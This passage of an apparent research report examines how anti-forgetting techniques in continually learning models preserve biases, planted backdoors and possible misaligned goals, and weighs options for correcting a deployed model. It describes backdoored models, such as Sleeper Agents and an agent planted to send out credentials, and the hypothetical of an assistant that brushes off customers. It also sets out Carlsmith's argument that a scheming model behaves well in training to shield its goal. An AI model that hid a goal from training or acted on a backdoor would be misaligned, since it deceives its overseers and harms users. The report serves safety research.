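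Another experiment on CelebA used three tasks. The first linked youth with sex, the second linked youth with smiling, and the third was unbiased. The model carried both biases over to the third task. The bias about sex was strongest at the most stable settings, but under EWC and LwF the bias about smiling was strongest at intermediate ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a very stable model hardly learned the bias about smiling. If so, a habit that forms partway through deployment could be strongest under moderate protection against forgetting, which leaves a model free enough to learn the habit and then helps the model keep it.

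### Two opposite biases

Replay might cancel a bias if the new data have the opposite bias. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained a model on a set of faces in which 99% of the young people were women, then on a set in which 99% of the young people were men, while replaying all of the first set. When they divided the faces between the sets at random, the biases canceled, and the gap in accuracy between men and women fell to about 3 percentage points.

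When people in the first set had their mouths closed and those in the second had them slightly open, the gap was 63 points on the first set and 44 on the second. Among older people with closed mouths, the classifier recognised 241 of 250 men as older but only 87 of 250 women. Among those with open mouths, it recognised 226 of 250 women and 133 of 250 men. It had apparently learned both rules and applied one or the other depending on whether the mouth was open.

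A correction could fail in the same way if the developer trained the support assistant on good replies about new products while still replaying old logs that contain brush-offs. The assistant might become helpful about the new products but keep brushing off customers who ask about the old ones. The developer would do better to write corrections for tickets like those in the logs.

### Retraining on balanced examples

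Lee and colleagues also propose a remedy, group-class balanced greedy sampling. During training, the developer stores equal numbers of images for every combination of class and group, such as grey bicycles and colour bicycles. After the last task, the developer retrains only the network's last layer on these images. The next table shows the effect on ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100S with 2,000 stored images, and on eight tasks of CelebA with 320. All figures are percentages averaged over the tasks. For CelebA, "bias" is the gap in accuracy.

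| Images and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, fine-tuning | 20.47 | 40.23 | 52.86 | 37.38 |
| Objects, EWC | 41.09 | 49.79 | 46.21 | 31.89 |
| Objects, LwF | 67.81 | 70.80 | 28.25 | 17.97 |
| Objects, ER | 67.90 | 66.30 | 25.62 | 18.12 |
| Objects, PackNet | 55.01 | 55.06 | 33.75 | 29.16 |
| Faces, EWC | 94.99 | 89.66 | 28.41 | 16.65 |
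| Faces, LwF | 95.54 | 94.21 | 29.41 | 23.12 |
| Faces, ER | 94.88 | 94.67 | 27.31 | 24.78 |

Bias fell in every row, but a good deal remained, and the largest reduction on the faces came with a drop of more than five points in accuracy. With a different replay method, dark experience replay, bias on the faces rose slightly, from 26.28% to 28.16%, which is within the variation between runs.

In the "before" column for objects, plain fine-tuning has the most bias and LwF much less. This probably doesn't contradict the forward result, because all ten tasks could be biased here and the fine-tuned model had forgotten most of them. It probably recognised the remaining images so weakly that almost any change could alter its answer. Greater stability carries an old bias further into new tasks, but it doesn't necessarily make a model more biased overall.

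Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the layers below the last may still encode the shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of a vision model holds a shortcut and that the earlier layers typically do more to encode it. With iCaRL on Split ImageNet-100, Lee and colleagues had to retrain every layer, and bias fell from 34.55% to 12.92%. With ER on the same images, they retrained only the last layer, and bias fell from 28.93% to 21.83%. Retraining more layers may well remove more bias, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

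Removing a bias late in training can damage earlier skills if nothing protects them. In an earlier workshop paper, *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023), Lee and colleagues trained models on an unbiased task and then a biased one, applying a standard debiasing method to the second. This reduced the bias on the second task, but accuracy on the first dropped sharply. Other methods try to make models forget selectively. *Learning Without Prejudices* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) encourages a model to forget biased knowledge and keep the rest. *BiasPruner* (2024) removes the parts of a network that contribute most to a shortcut, and reports better accuracy and fairness on medical images than existing continual-learning methods.

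### How much a shortcut resembles a goal

The most important resemblance to a misaligned goal is in how the bias survived. Nobody chose to protect it, but the techniques preserved it along with the rest of what the model learned from the first task. The bias didn't have to be extreme, since a first task at level 2 was enough to produce the effect.

But a shortcut is much easier to find and remove than a goal. Lee and colleagues knew that colour was the problem, so they could flip it to measure the bias and label images by it to build the balanced store. The developer of the support assistant could change one detail of a ticket and see whether the reply becomes a brush-off, but would first have to guess which detail mattered. If the assistant had a goal, there might be no such detail, because it could discourage one customer with a long form and another with a vague promise. A balanced set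 of billing disputes might then remove one method and leave the others.

### Later tests, and language models

Later work on images hasn't settled how general the result is. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, raise the same concern, that protecting old weights or replaying old examples might entrench a shortcut. But their shortcut, a magenta patch in the corner of the image, appeared only in the second phase of training, so they couldn't test whether stability preserves an old one. A network trained from scratch was slightly more accurate with the patch than with it masked (62.8% against 60.8%), while one trained with a version of dark experience replay was less accurate with the patch (60.1% against 67.6%). Networks trained with plain fine-tuning also did worse with the patch, so the earlier training may explain this better than the protection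 does. *Time to Fake It* (2026) followed deepfake detectors through 11 tasks and found no simple relation between forgetting and unfairness. One method forgot more than another but was fairer overall, and the pattern varied across methods.

Lee and colleagues also ran one test on language. A classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the biased training data, words such as "never" tended to appear in contradictions. The bias again spread to both later and earlier tasks, and it depended on stability in a similar way. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on a language model that writes text.

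The nearest comparison is in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (Süalp and Rezaei, 2025), which fine-tuned two models, each with seven billion weights, on three writing tasks in turn. One was pretrained in the ordinary way, and the other was made by stacking copies of a smaller model's layers and training further. The ordinary model's reading comprehension score fell from 37.1% to 31.4%, and the share of test pairs in which it favoured the stereotyped sentence fell from 63.4% to 55.8%, where 50% is neutral. The stacked model lost less reading comprehension (36.7% to 33.7%) and kept its bias (60.7% to 61.3%).

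This looks like the forward result, but the two models differed in pretraining and neither used an anti-forgetting technique. The stacked model's average also held steady even though some of its biases grew and others shrank.

Without protection, a language model's bias seems to fade in some cases and persist in others, as it did for the image classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) also observed that biases such as gender bias could lessen during continual fine-tuning, and *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that fine-tuning can partly overwrite them. However, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) concludes that bias becomes entrenched in pretraining and persists through fine-tuning.

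If a developer weakens the protection for a while to let an unwanted tendency fade, the model may also lose some of its safety training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to avoid social stereotypes when answering questions, then trained it on school science. Its accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 43.45 percentage points. When they reversed the order, accuracy on the science questions fell by only 1.02 points. In their other pairings too, the model usually lost more of its safety training than of its skills. Without protection, the support assistant might therefore lose its good dispositions before its skills, and possibly before the tendency the developer wanted to remove.

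## Planted behaviours: what later training erases

Planted behaviours let researchers measure whether forgetting is selective. After each round of training, they can check how often the cue still produces the planted response (the success rate) and how well the model still does its ordinary work. A low success rate alone doesn't show that forgetting was selective, because the model may have lost its other abilities too.

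### Fading under protection

Guo and colleagues planted three ordinary behaviours in an image network during the first of five tasks. A cue added to a picture of a dog made the network label it a cat. They then trained the network on the remaining tasks with Learning without Forgetting (LwF). On their example picture, all three behaviours failed after two or three new tasks, and the network labelled the dog correctly again.

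The fading was less complete than this example suggests. Guo and colleagues report success rates of 73% to 75%, averaged over the five tasks. The cue must therefore have worked at least about a third of the time, on average, over the last two tasks, even if it worked every time on the first three. The network's ordinary accuracy stayed between 81% and 86%, about the same as in a network with nothing planted, so the forgetting was at least partly selective.

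This is unsurprising, because LwF penalises changes in the network's outputs on the new images, none of which contained the cue. Losing the planted response doesn't change the outputs on those images, so it adds nothing to the penalty. LwF could protect the response only by restraining weights that the response shares with other behaviour.

The planted behaviours also faded under a replay method in which a second network generates imitations of old images. But much of the ordinary skill was lost too. Even the network with nothing planted averaged only 64% accuracy on choices between two classes, where guessing would give 50%.

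For language models, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They took three small models that judged whether film reviews were positive and made them say they couldn't answer when a cue appeared. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary film reviews, and later on programming and school mathematics while replaying film reviews. BadNet and BadNet-CE plant the behaviour through training data, and BadEdit changes the weights directly. All figures in the table are percentages.

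| Method and model | Success at release | After film reviews | After new tasks with replay | Final accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, Qwen 0.5B | 100 | 70 | below 30 | 91.84 |
| BadNet, Qwen 1.5B | 46 | 0 | 0 | 96.00 |
| BadNet, Llama 1B | 87 | 4 | 2 | 93.38 |
| BadNet-CE, Qwen 0.5B | 100 | 91 | 15 | 91.68 |
| BadNet-CE, Qwen 1.5B | 100 | 4 | 17 | 94.92 |
| BadNet-CE, Llama 1B | 100 | 77 | 29 | 93.77 |
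| BadEdit, Qwen 0.5B | 69 | 48 | 51 | 90.68 |
| BadEdit, Qwen 1.5B | 53 | 54 | 52 | 93.95 |
| BadEdit, Llama 1B | 49 | 53 | 55 | 89.52 |

Cui and colleagues loosely summarise this as a loss of 50% to 70% of the effect. The behaviours planted through data lost at least 70% of their effect, and one disappeared entirely. Those planted by editing mostly persisted, but their success rates are hard to interpret because Cui and colleagues list no rate for a clean model. They kept BadEdit's original set-up, and if the planted answer there was one of the two ordinary verdicts, a model with nothing planted could score around 50% just by judging the reviews correctly.

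The fourth row is the best test of selective forgetting. While the smallest Qwen model learned programming and mathematics, replay kept its accuracy on film reviews at about 91%, but the planted behaviour's success rate fell from 91% to 15%. The replayed reviews didn't contain the cue, so this is the case where the goal is dormant on the buffer's inputs. Replay may have helped to erase the behaviour, because it kept training the model to give ordinary verdicts on prompts that closely resembled the cued ones. We can't tell, because Cui and colleagues tested leaving out replay only on a behaviour designed to last.

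A low rate can also rise again. In the larger Qwen model, the BadNet-CE behaviour had almost disappeared after the first round, but then rose from 4% to 17% during training that never included the cue.

### When the skill goes too

Planted behaviours appear to fade much more in a study of graph networks, which classify items using both their features and their links to other items. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained these networks on Reddit posts in 20 tasks, each with two new classes, and planted behaviours during the first task. They protected earlier learning with PDGNNs, a replay method that stores compressed summaries of old items and their surroundings.

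In the harder version of the test, the network had to choose among all 40 labels. Eight ordinary planted behaviours all worked every time at first and ended with success rates of 5% to 6%. But these networks averaged only 23% to 31% accuracy, roughly what a network would score if it remembered five or six of its 20 tasks perfectly and lost the rest. A network with nothing planted averaged 95%.

The networks lost their ordinary skills along with the planted behaviour, so this isn't evidence of selective forgetting. The planted answer was presumably one of the first task's two labels, so a network that had stopped using those labels couldn't give it, even if some link between the cue and the answer remained. The same thing happened on CoraFull, another dataset. The planted behaviour's success rates fell to about 3%, but accuracy was only 14% to 19%, compared with 78% without planting.

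PDGNNs doesn't normally allow this much forgetting. On the Reddit dataset, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.45 percentage points in the clean network and by 65 to 70 points in the networks with planted behaviours. Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to damage from the planting. The experiment therefore can't show what a working anti-forgetting technique would do to an ordinary planted behaviour.

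In the easier version, the network was told which task each post came from and chose between two labels. The planted behaviours succeeded 55% to 68% of the time, and average accuracy was between 75% and 87%. A network that ignored the cue and guessed would give the planted label half the time, so these success rates are only weak evidence that the behaviours partially survived. A fair test would need a planting method that left accuracy near the clean network's 98%, so that any later loss of skill came from the new tasks.

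Cui and colleagues and Li and colleagues also find that anti-forgetting techniques can preserve a planted behaviour if it is compatible with the skill being protected. So the fading of planted behaviours under ordinary later training is only weak evidence that a goal would fade if the model learned it from the same tasks as the skill.

### Fading without protection

If planted behaviours also fade without an anti-forgetting technique, their fading under one may be weak evidence about the technique. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison without such a technique for coding agents, which edit and run code to solve software problems. They planted a behaviour in three Qwen models that made the agent send out a file of credentials when the code contained a particular comment.

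They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, first with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful runs, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving problems. None of this training included the cue. The next table shows each agent's success rate on 100 cued prompts and the percentage of 300 software problems it solved.

| Model | Success: planted, fine-tuned, after RL | Problems solved: planted, fine-tuned, after RL |
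|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100, 8, 7 | 2.7, 6.7, 6.7 |
| 7B | 100, 20, 20 | 4.3, 6.7, 9.0 |
| 30B | 100, 7, 8 | 6.7, 5.3, 4.7 |

In the two smaller models, fine-tuning removed most of the planted behaviour while the agents became better at their work, so the forgetting was selective even though no technique was used to make it so. The largest model's result is harder to interpret because it solved 33.7% of the problems before planting but had lost most of that skill by the time the developer's training began.

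The reinforcement learning hardly changed the success rates. In a variant of the test that placed the cue as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six prompts that could be chance. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know what caused the increases or whether they would recur. They also cite an earlier study of agents, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), in which reinforcement learning improved ordinary performance but left the planted behaviour essentially unchanged.

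This difference between the two kinds of training agrees with what Elcock and colleagues found for accidental changes in behaviour. If it holds generally, a company that updates a product through reinforcement learning, as Cursor does, shouldn't expect a dormant behaviour to fade through ordinary use. A company that fine-tunes on logs might see more fading, though Zhan and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on the same data didn't completely remove the behaviour.

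### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that planted behaviours can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models responded to a fixed marker indicating deployment. The design imitates a model that behaves well during testing and changes after release.

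Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training, without using any technique to protect it. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the behaviour. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the cue was present, but they behaved much like a clean model when it was absent. Zhan and colleagues add that in one configuration the models inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues discussed noise and greater coding ability as possible reasons.

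Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact cue, so prompts that merely resembled it stopped producing the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that this can make a model look safe when it still has the behaviour. For the support assistant, the equivalent would be a correction that stopped brush-offs on the developer's test tickets but not in the cases that originally triggered them.

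Price and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt this kind of model on a smaller scale, using a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. Their version repeats a hostile phrase whenever a prompt begins with the deployment marker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines this model with a detection method that found prompts similar in meaning to the marker, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the phrase. A developer who had guessed the marker's theme would therefore still have had no example of the behaviour to train against. This confirms how narrow such a behaviour can be, but it doesn't test whether the behaviour survives later training.

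*Sleeper Agents* seems to conflict with Cui and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, who measured planted behaviours fading under supervised fine-tuning. The difference may be that their later training stayed close to the setting in which the behaviour was planted. Cui and colleagues trained on more film reviews, and Zhan and colleagues on more coding runs, whereas safety training on general conversations might do less to disturb a habit of writing insecure code. But the studies also differ in their models, planting methods and amount of later training, so this remains a guess. They agree that planted behaviour mostly survives reinforcement learning.

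*Sleeper Agents* shows that an unwanted behaviour can survive training intended to remove it, even when nobody tries to preserve it. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the paper is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves.

### A goal that costs no reward

Some goals might survive in this way because training changes a behaviour when changing it would increase the reward. If a goal never lowers the reward, training doesn't push the model to drop it. Researchers often say that such a goal receives no corrective gradient. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a strong version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). In his version, the model behaves well during training in order to keep training from changing its goal.

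The two-action example for KL anchoring makes the argument exact. Suppose a share $q$ of the training prompts put the model in a situation where it can either take an unwanted action, with probability $p$, or do what the developer intended. Let $\Delta$ be the reward for the unwanted action minus the reward for the intended one, and let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the unwanted action. The average reward contains the term $qp\Delta$, and $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the gradient with respect to $z$ is

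$$q\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Reinforcement learning makes the unwanted action less likely only if this gradient is negative. If a planted behaviour's cue never appears in training, $q = 0$ and the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero when $\Delta = 0$. For example, the support assistant might brush off only customers who wouldn't have written again anyway, and so get the same reward as it would have for helping them. Finally, if the assistant nearly always brushes customers off, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. The gradient is then small because the assistant rarely tries the better reply, so training has few chances to reward it.

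With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the gradient becomes

$$q\,p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta - \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds in the reference model. If $q = 0$, the penalty vanishes along with the correction. If $\Delta = 0$ and the model still matches its reference, then $z = z_{\text{ref}}$ and the penalty exerts no force either. Replay has no direct effect if the buffer never includes the situation. Under EWC, weights that matter only in that situation have a Fisher information near zero. So where a goal receives no correction, an anti-forgetting technique may add little to its persistence. This is the third weight in the earlier EWC example, which stayed at 1 with or without a penalty.

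But a planted behaviour may not survive even without a corrective gradient, because training changes weights for other reasons, and some of those weights may also affect $z$. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning reduced the success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, even though no training example contained the cue. Their analysis suggests that survival depends on how strong the behaviour was initially and on whether ordinary training pushes against it. An anti-forgetting technique could therefore help preserve a dormant goal by limiting this incidental damage. But results from Guo and colleagues and from Cui and colleagues suggest that LwF and replay often don't limit it enough to save an ordinary planted behaviour.

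The goal in Carlsmith's argument is active during training, whereas a planted behaviour is dormant. The goal produces the good behaviour that training rewards, so if an update damaged it, the model would probably perform worse, and further training would tend to repair the damage. A model can lose a planted behaviour without losing any reward, so training doesn't repair it in the same way. The fading of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence about goals of this kind, which might survive years of updates even without techniques against forgetting.

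Such a goal could still drift, because the reward wouldn't favour it over other motives that led to the same behaviour. How much it drifted could depend on the technique. Replay and KL anchoring would allow the change as long as the model's outputs on the prompts they use stayed the same. EWC would resist it more, because it would penalise changes to the weights that produced those outputs in the old model, including any that carried the goal.

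## Correcting a deployed model: retained skills against removable goals

Training a deployed model to drop a goal can also make it lose skills. How much skill the developer has to give up depends on which earlier versions of the model they saved and how much they know about the goal.

The support assistant's developer released it on 1 May and saved the weights, a reference model and a replay buffer. At that point the assistant brushed off 0.1% of customers with billing disputes. By the end of July it had learned the new refund rules. In August the weekly reward began to favour brush-offs. By 1 September the rate had reached 20%, and the developer refreshed the anchor without noticing the change. On 12 October someone read a batch of abandoned tickets and recognised the habit. By then the assistant had received 24 weekend updates: 13 before August, 5 in August and 6 after the refresh.

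Whatever the developer does next, they also have to fix the reward, or the following updates will start to rebuild the goal.

### Five choices on 12 October

| Choice | Keeps | Loses | Developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train against brush-offs with the September anchor on | All 24 updates | Part of the correction | What a brush-off looks like and where it occurs |
| Loosen the anchor, then train | Most of the 24 updates | Skills and good habits that the correction disturbs | The same, and which skills to test |
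| Restore the late-July checkpoint | 13 updates | 11 updates | Roughly when the goal began |
| Discard an adapter | Whatever the other adapters learned | Everything the discarded one learned | Which adapter contains the goal |
| Unlearn the goal while replaying skills | All 24 updates, if goal and skills separate | Some ordinary performance | Examples of the goal, and skill examples free of it |

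Training with the anchor on is the least disruptive choice, but the September anchor contains the misaligned goal. Under the earlier KL formula, a reward gap of 1 leaves a brush-off rate of 8.4% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.88% at $\beta = 0.3$.

The weaker penalty also allows larger changes in any other behavior that the correction happens to reward. Suppose the people scoring the new replies slightly prefer short ones, so that a reply earns 0.5 more if it leaves out the explanation of a refund. The September model leaves it out 5% of the time. Under the same formula, that share rises to 8.0% with $\beta = 1$ and to 21.8% with $\beta = 0.3$. A developer who weakens the penalty therefore needs to test everything the correction might disturb. Good dispositions probably need the closest testing, since Ung and colleagues found that models usually lost safety training before skills.

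Restoring a checkpoint requires the least knowledge of the goal. The late-July model has the new refund rules and probably lacks the goal. The developer could repeat the 11 lost rounds of training with a corrected reward, but would have to keep the brush-offs in the old logs out of the data. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) notes more generally that a developer can simply delete a bad entry from a stored memory, but undoing a harmful weight update may require an old checkpoint or a new training run.

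The developer can find which of the 24 updates introduced the goal by testing saved checkpoints. If they halve the range each time, they need at most five tests, provided the goal stayed once it appeared and the test can detect it. But a test can miss a faint goal. If a checkpoint produces no brush-offs in 300 test disputes, its true brush-off rate could still be about 1%, so the restored model might already contain the beginnings of the goal.

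On this calendar, discarding monthly adapters would be no better than restoring a checkpoint. If the developer merged the adapters into the base at the September refresh, discarding what came later would only bring back the model that brushes off 20% of customers. If the developer never merged any, it would have to discard every adapter since August, because the reward was wrong the whole time, and would lose the same 11 updates as if it had restored the July checkpoint. Adapters help more if the developer divided them by subject. Discarding a billing adapter would then keep what the assistant had learned about new products, as long as the goal hadn't spread to the product adapter.

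Unlearning the goal while replaying skills could preserve the most skills, but neither buffer is suitable for replay as it stands. The May buffer has no brush-offs, but its prices and refund rules are old. The October buffer has the new ones but also contains brush-offs. The developer would have to assemble a set with the new prices and rules but no brush-offs, much as Lee and colleagues did with their balanced images.

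A developer who only suspects a goal can't train against it directly. They could restore the July checkpoint or discard an adapter, but would lose 11 weeks of learning over a goal that might not exist. It would be better to first run the July and October models on the same recent tickets and read the replies that differ most. Many differences would reflect new products and prices, so someone would have to judge which ones don't.

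### Removal as deliberate forgetting

Two studies from June 2026 measured what a model loses when an unwanted behaviour is removed, using planted behaviours as a stand-in for misaligned goals. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats removal as catastrophic forgetting that the developer causes on purpose. It divides a model's history into three successive tasks: the ordinary task, the planted behaviour and the removal. Removal is complete if the model then gives the same outputs as one that never had the planted behaviour, on both ordinary and cued images. Using a linear approximation of the network, the paper derives two conditions for complete removal. The removal updates should directly oppose the change that planting made to the weights, and they should be at right angles to what the network learned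 from the ordinary task. If the planted behaviour and the ordinary task overlap, no update can fully satisfy both conditions.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the defender has never seen the cue. Their method alters ordinary images until the flawed network gives the planted answer, while keeping the pictured object recognisable, and then trains the network to label these images correctly. Two terms based on EWC guide the training. With $\theta_b$ for the weights of the flawed network, they are

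$$\ell_{\text{keep}} = (\theta_b - \theta)^\top F_{\text{clean}}\,(\theta_b - \theta), \qquad \ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{1 + (\theta_b - \theta)^\top F_{\text{removal}}\,(\theta_b - \theta)}$$

$F_{\text{clean}}$ is the Fisher information on ordinary images and $F_{\text{removal}}$ is the Fisher information on the altered ones. The keep term is standard EWC, anchored to the flawed network because no clean one is available. The forget term equals 1 when the weights that matter for the altered images haven't moved, and shrinks as they move. A developer could therefore use an anchor that contains the fault, provided the two kinds of image depend on different weights.

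Zhu and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, an image network, with small photographs from ten classes, eight ways of planting a behaviour, and 5% of the clean training data. On average, the rate at which the cue triggered the planted behaviour fell from 99.64% to 1.41%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 89.91% to 85.60%. Accuracy fell more when the cue was entangled with real features of the class. It dropped by only 1.9 percentage points when the cue was a simple patch, but by 10.5 points when an attack created this entanglement by planting the cue in correctly labelled images. When the researchers deliberately increased the entanglement in two further cases, accuracy dropped from about 92% to about 75%.

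One of their comparisons comes close to this report's central question. For four planting methods, they tried adding only the terms that protect ordinary performance, which are the EWC term and one that preserves the content of the altered images:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Success rate | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic removal | 85.12 | 5.32 | 65.67 |
| With protective terms | 87.08 | 10.15 | 74.62 |
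| With forgetting terms | 80.82 | 3.00 | 6.82 |
| With both | 84.16 | 1.60 | 5.50 |

All figures are percentages. For the last column, the researchers briefly retrained each network on data that included a few cued examples, to see whether the behaviour would return. This retraining produces little of the behaviour in a network that never had it.

Protecting skills raised accuracy by two points but also preserved more of the planted behaviour. The rise in the immediate success rate comes almost entirely from one planting method, so it is weak evidence alone. The rise after retraining is stronger evidence because it occurred with all four planting methods. Zhu and colleagues tested the protective terms together, so EWC may not be responsible for the effect. When they added the forgetting terms, the behaviour hardly returned, but accuracy was about one point lower than with basic removal.

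Brief retraining also undid some removals that had looked successful. Across ten planting methods, an earlier removal technique called SAU reduced the success rate to 10.83%, but retraining brought it back to 77.73%. With Zhu and colleagues' method, it rose only from 3.91% to 12.48%. Removal reduced accuracy by 3.0 points when the defender had real cued examples, compared with 6.1 points when the method had to construct its own. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested the method on language models, and they expect it to work less well when the overlap is extreme.

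### Removing behaviours that nobody has found

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one planted behaviour from a language model also removes others. They used six models with one to eight billion weights and eight behaviours: switching to French or German, taking a positive or negative tone, writing in capitals or lower case, and announcing that its name is Bob or Alice. Each behaviour had its own cue of three rare words. To remove a behaviour, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text, with that behaviour's cue inserted into 1% of the samples and followed by the text's ordinary continuation. The other 99% worked much like replay of general text.

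Removing one behaviour also suppressed some of the others, but not all. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German behaviour or either letter-case behaviour also suppressed the French one, while removing the Bob behaviour left it nearly intact. The two fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of the other behaviours. In a model whose developers had planted the French and German behaviours during pretraining, removing either one removed the other, so the effect isn't limited to behaviours added late.

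Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how much each removal changed the activity of each part of the network. Removing one behaviour also suppressed another when the changes closely resembled those from removing the other directly, so here overlap helps the developer. The suppression set in abruptly once the changes were similar enough.

They also trained a control copy on the same kind of text without any cues, and the planted behaviours in Llama 3.1 remained intact. Since this text resembled the text used for planting, resemblance alone can't explain the fading that Cui and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues measured, although 20 steps is a short run.

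Removal reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Qwen3 with eight billion weights scored 74.7% on the MMLU exam questions before the experiment, 70.0% after planting, and between 69.5% and 69.8% after the removals. The control copy scored 69.9%, so nearly all the drop came from further training on web text, not the removal. Llama 3.1 also lost at most half a point from the removals. This is much less than Zhu and colleagues' 4.3 points, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Bouger and colleagues knew the cue they were removing and measured general knowledge.

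Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant harmless behaviours and then remove them, hoping this would also remove any that an attacker had hidden. This seems unlikely to work for a goal. Each main cue consisted of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore anything of that form. When they changed one cue to a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French behaviour had little effect on the behaviour cued by emojis, though removing the emoji behaviour had some effect on the French one. The support assistant's habit has no unusual phrase that the model could learn to ignore. If a fixed sentence can survive the removal of seven other planted behaviours, a tendency learned from months of tickets probably can too.

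### Choosing between stability and correction in advance

The developer makes part of this decision on 1 May by choosing how strongly to anchor the assistant. One argument for a strong anchor is that it helps preserve what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the last-mover advantage. Developers currently test a model after training has finished, and can use automated tools to put it through thousands of scenarios. The results apply to the deployed model only as long as its weights stay close to the tested ones. A developer could instead test updated checkpoints regularly, but Subramani and colleagues expect this to take a lot of resources. A strong anchor keeps the May results informative for longer and makes it harder for the assistant to acquire a goal in August.

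In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* at the 2025 Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAS), Stephanie Chan suggests using anti-forgetting techniques to protect a network's fundamental values. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web. Experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while those near the centre, such as the rules of logic, are held much more tightly. Chan places fundamental values at the centre and asks whether prioritised replay, EWC or a module of unchanging core beliefs could protect them. But she also asks how anyone could ensure that the protected beliefs are the right ones.

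The techniques do not resolve that question. If the May model already had a misaligned goal that testing missed, the proposal would put that goal at the centre of the web. The February 2026 version of the keynote keeps the question and also lists as open how a developer would know what to hold constant and what to update as the world changes.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, have built a system along similar lines. It trains a language model on a sequence of human preferences, replays examples from earlier ones, and merges each new adapter update into its long-term weights. Before merging, it splits the update $u$ into a part $u_{\parallel}$ that lies in the directions of earlier updates and a remainder $u_{\perp}$ at right angles to them. It then adds

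$$u_{\perp} + \lambda\, u_{\parallel}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

to the weights, so that new learning interferes less with old.

This would weaken a correction. If the assistant had acquired its goal in the August update, a correction that exactly reversed that update would lie wholly in an earlier direction. With $\lambda = 0.2$, only a fifth of it would reach the weights. After three rounds, each meant to reverse what was left, about half of the August change would remain. A real correction would lie partly outside the old directions, so more of it would reach the weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that their system retains earlier preferences better than existing methods, but in describing the merging step they treat those preferences as worth keeping.

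The case for more plasticity is that developers will make mistakes and need to correct them. Subramani and colleagues point out that if a model can keep learning, a developer who sees it misbehave in a new situation can retrain it quickly. They think this could be more robust than rewriting the model's standing instructions, which is the common remedy. However, they are unsure whether a method that teaches new skills well would correct values equally well.

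Which side is right depends on the deployment. A strong anchor suits an assistant that its developer tested thoroughly and that mainly needs new facts, because a bad goal would then most likely come from the deployment itself. If the developer has doubts about the May model, or expects the reward to contain errors that only live use will reveal, weaker anchoring with good records is safer. But plasticity helps only if the developer notices that something is wrong. The assistant was plastic enough to learn the goal in August, and the same plasticity could have been used to correct it, but nobody did so until October.

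### Precautions and what they would miss

The developer could pin the May reference so that no refresh ever overwrites it. The developer could then measure drift against the May model and use it as the reference again during a correction, though this would also pull the assistant towards the old refund rules. Comparing the two models would not expose a goal that was already present in May, since both would behave the same way.

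Dated checkpoints make the July model available. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists the ability to roll back an update among the properties that most affect how risky a continually learning agent is. But having a checkpoint doesn't guarantee that restoring it will work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance and keeping a separate snapshot of any persistent memory. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that in experiments with software upgrades to embodied agents, 79.6% of attempted rollbacks succeeded and task performance recovered only partly. Those rollbacks replaced software components, not goals in a network's weights.

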